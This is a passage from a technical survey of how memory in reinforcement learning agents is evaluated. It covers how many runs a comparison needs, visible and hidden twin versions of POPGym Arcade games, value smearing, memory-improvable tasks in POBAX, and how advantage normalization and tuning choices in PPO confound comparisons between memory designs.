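In the ball task, detecting a difference of 20 points takes 3 pairs, a difference of 10 points takes 11, and a difference of 5 points takes 43. If the comparison uses only yes-or-no verdicts on whether each run acquired the task, detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that did takes 93 pairs.

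Other memory tasks may need more runs, because an agent often either learns to use the cue or only guesses. Malegaonkar and colleagues found this pattern in Minigrid Memory. Suppose one design learns the task in 70% of runs and another in 30%, and a run scores 1 if the agent learns and 0.5 if it doesn't. The average scores are 0.85 and 0.65, a difference of 0.2. The variance of the difference between single runs is $0.25 \times (0.21 + 0.21) = 0.105$, so a researcher would need about 21 runs of each design to detect it. The POPGym comparison, the main Ballet results and the rune mazes all used three runs, and Memory Gym used five.

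Estimating the LSTM's lead to within 5 points on the 64 original test maps takes 21 pairs of training runs. Estimating it equally well for maps in general would take 178 pairs, because the 64 maps may not be typical. Testing on more maps would take much less work than adding that many training runs.

### A visible twin of each game

A researcher can also remove the need for memory from the game instead of limiting the agent. POPGym Arcade has ten games, each with a fully observable and a partially observable version. The two versions have the same rules, actions and image size, so the same network can play both.

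The fully observable version of a task can remove the need for memory without revealing the answer. In Mine Sweeper, the image in that version keeps every number the agent has uncovered but doesn't show the mines, so an agent with perfect memory could do equally well in both versions. In the robot-arm tasks, however, the full state of the simulation includes which mug hides the ball.

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* uses the twins to calculate two quantities. The Observability Gap is how much an agent with memory loses when the game hides information:

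$$\text{Gap} = J_{\text{memory}}(\text{visible}) - J_{\text{memory}}(\text{hidden}),$$

where $J$ is the average return. The Memory Bias is how much adding a memory changes the score when there is nothing to remember:

$$\text{Bias} = J_{\text{memory}}(\text{visible}) - J_{\text{memoryless}}(\text{visible}).$$

Together they split the ordinary benchmark score into three parts:

$$J_{\text{memory}}(\text{hidden}) = J_{\text{memoryless}}(\text{visible}) + \text{Bias} - \text{Gap}.$$

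Two designs can get nearly the same score even when their memories aren't equally good. GatedDeltaNet averaged 0.469 on the hidden versions and MinGRU, a simplified GRU, averaged 0.471. GatedDeltaNet's gap was 0.090 smaller, so it lost less when information disappeared, but its bias was 0.091 more negative, which cancelled the benefit.

The average bias was negative for all seven memory designs. Adding a memory made agents worse at the visible games, even though the network could bypass the memory through a direct connection. In tests on Battleship and Mine Sweeper, a larger internal state tended to reduce the gap, while too many memory layers made the bias worse. Researchers can therefore use the two measures to find different ways to improve a network.

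A small gap isn't always a good sign, because an agent that fails at both versions also has a gap of zero. Agents did no better on Autoencode when nothing was hidden, so forgetting alone can't explain their low scores on the ordinary version.

### Paying attention to a past that doesn't matter

In a fully observable game, the current image contains everything needed to estimate future reward, so a network could ignore the rest of the episode. Wang and colleagues tested whether trained networks do. They calculated how much the network's value estimate $Q$ at the end of a stretch of play would change if an earlier observation $o_t$ changed slightly, then expressed it as a share of the total:

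$$\delta(t) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{o_t} Q \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert \nabla_{o_i} Q \rVert}.$$

If the network used only the current image, that image's share would be 1. But observations from the first two-thirds of the episode had a substantial share in every visible game and with every memory design. The researchers call this value smearing.

Even with smearing, the network's estimates can be right in ordinary episodes, because earlier images often contain much of the same information as the current one. Smearing becomes a problem when the earlier images are unusual. When Wang and colleagues added noise to one past image in recorded episodes, the agent's later value estimates and preferred action changed.

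To check whether the noise might have only confused the layers that process images, the researchers shuffled the first few observations of each episode, so that every image was normal but the order was unfamiliar. Later estimates changed again, both for the LRU on Battleship and Mine Sweeper and for a transformer on the pole task, so the disturbance must have come through memory. A benchmark that tests agents only on the kind of episodes they produce themselves can miss this weakness. The researchers suspect that smearing also contributes to the negative bias, but they haven't shown this.

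Measuring how far back an agent looks can also reveal shortcuts. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (2025) checks such a measure on tasks where the right distance is known, such as repeating the observation from 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps ago. By this measure, an agent that did well at Repeat First by copying its last answer should look back only a step or two, however long the episode.

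### Does more information raise the score?

Researchers can also test the task itself before comparing memory designs. Tao and colleagues call a task memory improvable if an agent with more information outscores one with less, using roughly the same algorithm and network. If the extra information doesn't raise the score, a better memory probably won't either.

A version of Battleship played by three agents shows which score a memory design should be judged against. The first agent learns only whether its last shot hit. The second sees a grid of all its past hits and misses, which is what a perfect memory would contain. The third also sees the ships. The second agent's score is a fair target for a memory design, but no memory could bring an agent up to the third's score, because the ships' positions aren't in the history. A large gap between the first and third agents' scores therefore doesn't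 show how much of that gap better memory could close.

Scores on some popular tasks don't reliably reflect memory. In simulated robot control with hidden positions or velocities, Tao and colleagues gave a memoryless agent the full state and a recurrent agent only part of it. Over 30 runs, the recurrent agent did better more often than not. For example, it scored higher on Ant and Walker, two of the simulated robots, when it saw only positions. Recovering the hidden velocities can't explain this, because the memoryless agent already had them. The recurrent network must have helped in some other way, such as making training easier.

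Tao and colleagues therefore selected tasks that pass the test for their benchmark, POBAX, which includes mazes, Battleship, robot control and the survival game Crafter. In Crafter, they created a gap by cropping the inventory out of the image, so the agent has to remember what it is carrying. Three memory-based methods all scored between the less-informed agent and the better-informed reference on the POBAX tasks, again over 30 runs.

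Whether a task passes also depends on how the agents train. In a maze, agents generally did better when they trained on 256 copies of the game at once instead of 64, for the same total number of steps. Tao and colleagues recommend settings for each task under which both reference agents learn. They left out a third maze because it was too hard for all three methods.

A task may pass the test because extra information raises the score, even if a recurrent agent improves mainly by counting steps. Researchers therefore still need to run a memoryless agent that receives the step number.

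### A training setting mistaken for a weakness of recurrence

When the GRU first failed at Searing Spotlights, Pleines and colleagues suspected that moving spotlights disturb recurrent agents in particular. Experiments with spotlights in another game, BossFight, seemed to support the idea.

They later tested a version in which everything stays visible, changing one training setting or game option at a time. The table gives the average success rate over five runs, at the best point in training.

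| Agent and settings | Success |
|---|---|
| GRU, old settings | 43% |
| GRU, tighter limit on each policy change | 52% |
| GRU, advantage normalization off | 100% |
| Transformer-XL, old settings | 69% |
| Memoryless, old settings | 96% |

Normalization rescales the advantages, PPO's estimates of how much better each action was than expected. It subtracts the average $\bar A$ in a batch and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_A$:

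$$\hat A = \frac{A - \bar A}{\sigma_A}.$$

Normalizing the advantages is harmless if they already vary a lot. In Searing Spotlights they were only about 0.0002, and normalization scaled some of them to more than 5. Tiny errors in the estimates could then cause large changes to the network. The training gradients were typically more than 12 times as large with normalization as without it, and Pleines and colleagues suggest that the updates kept overshooting.

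The GRU's Memory Bias, as POPGym Arcade defines it, was $0.43 - 0.96 = -0.53$ with the old settings. Changing one setting removed the GRU's disadvantage, so that figure reflected a particular combination of network and training method. The reason normalization did so much less harm to the memoryless agent remains unclear.

Turning off normalization also helped in Mortar Mayhem and Mystery Path. An earlier large study of PPO had found that normalization hardly mattered, but Pleines and colleagues point out that the study used control tasks with returns in the thousands, while returns in the finite Memory Gym games are at most 2.

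The reward can hide differences between memory designs too, as Malegaonkar and colleagues found in a tile-based version of Mystery Path. With a reward only for reaching the end, their five memory designs all succeeded between 14% and 20% of the time, perhaps because exploration and credit assignment were difficult. Adding a bonus for exploring raised GatedDeltaNet to 63% and RetNet to 56%, but the GRU only to 18%. The memoryless agent fell from 6% to almost zero, so the bonus didn't make memory unnecessary.

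### Giving each design a fair chance

A design can also score worse than others because its settings don't suit it. Malegaonkar and colleagues used one configuration for every network, which is simple but may favour some of them. Tao and colleagues fixed general settings, such as network width, for each task and tuned the settings specific to each algorithm. This takes more computation, and the result still depends on which settings they fixed.

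Pleines and colleagues tuned the GRU and Transformer-XL separately. They changed one setting at a time, then tried combinations. To save computation, they ran each candidate only once per game and, after 2,000 updates, stopped those outside the top quarter. This cutoff favours settings that produce quick progress. They also did most of the tuning on the finite games. This may have hurt Transformer-XL in the endless games, where a higher learning rate late in training helped it.

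Pleines and colleagues didn't tune the LSTM. It completed only 2.2 commands in Mortar Mayhem, while the GRU's runs averaged between 4.2 and 6.2. The two networks are so similar that tuning could plausibly account for much of the difference, and the researchers draw no firm conclusions from it.

Reveron-Fonseca tried three learning rates for two of the new agents and excluded those training runs from the comparison, so that a learning rate couldn't look good just because it happened to suit the runs in the final test. The frame-stacking agent's average success over training ranged from 12% to 42% depending on the learning rate.
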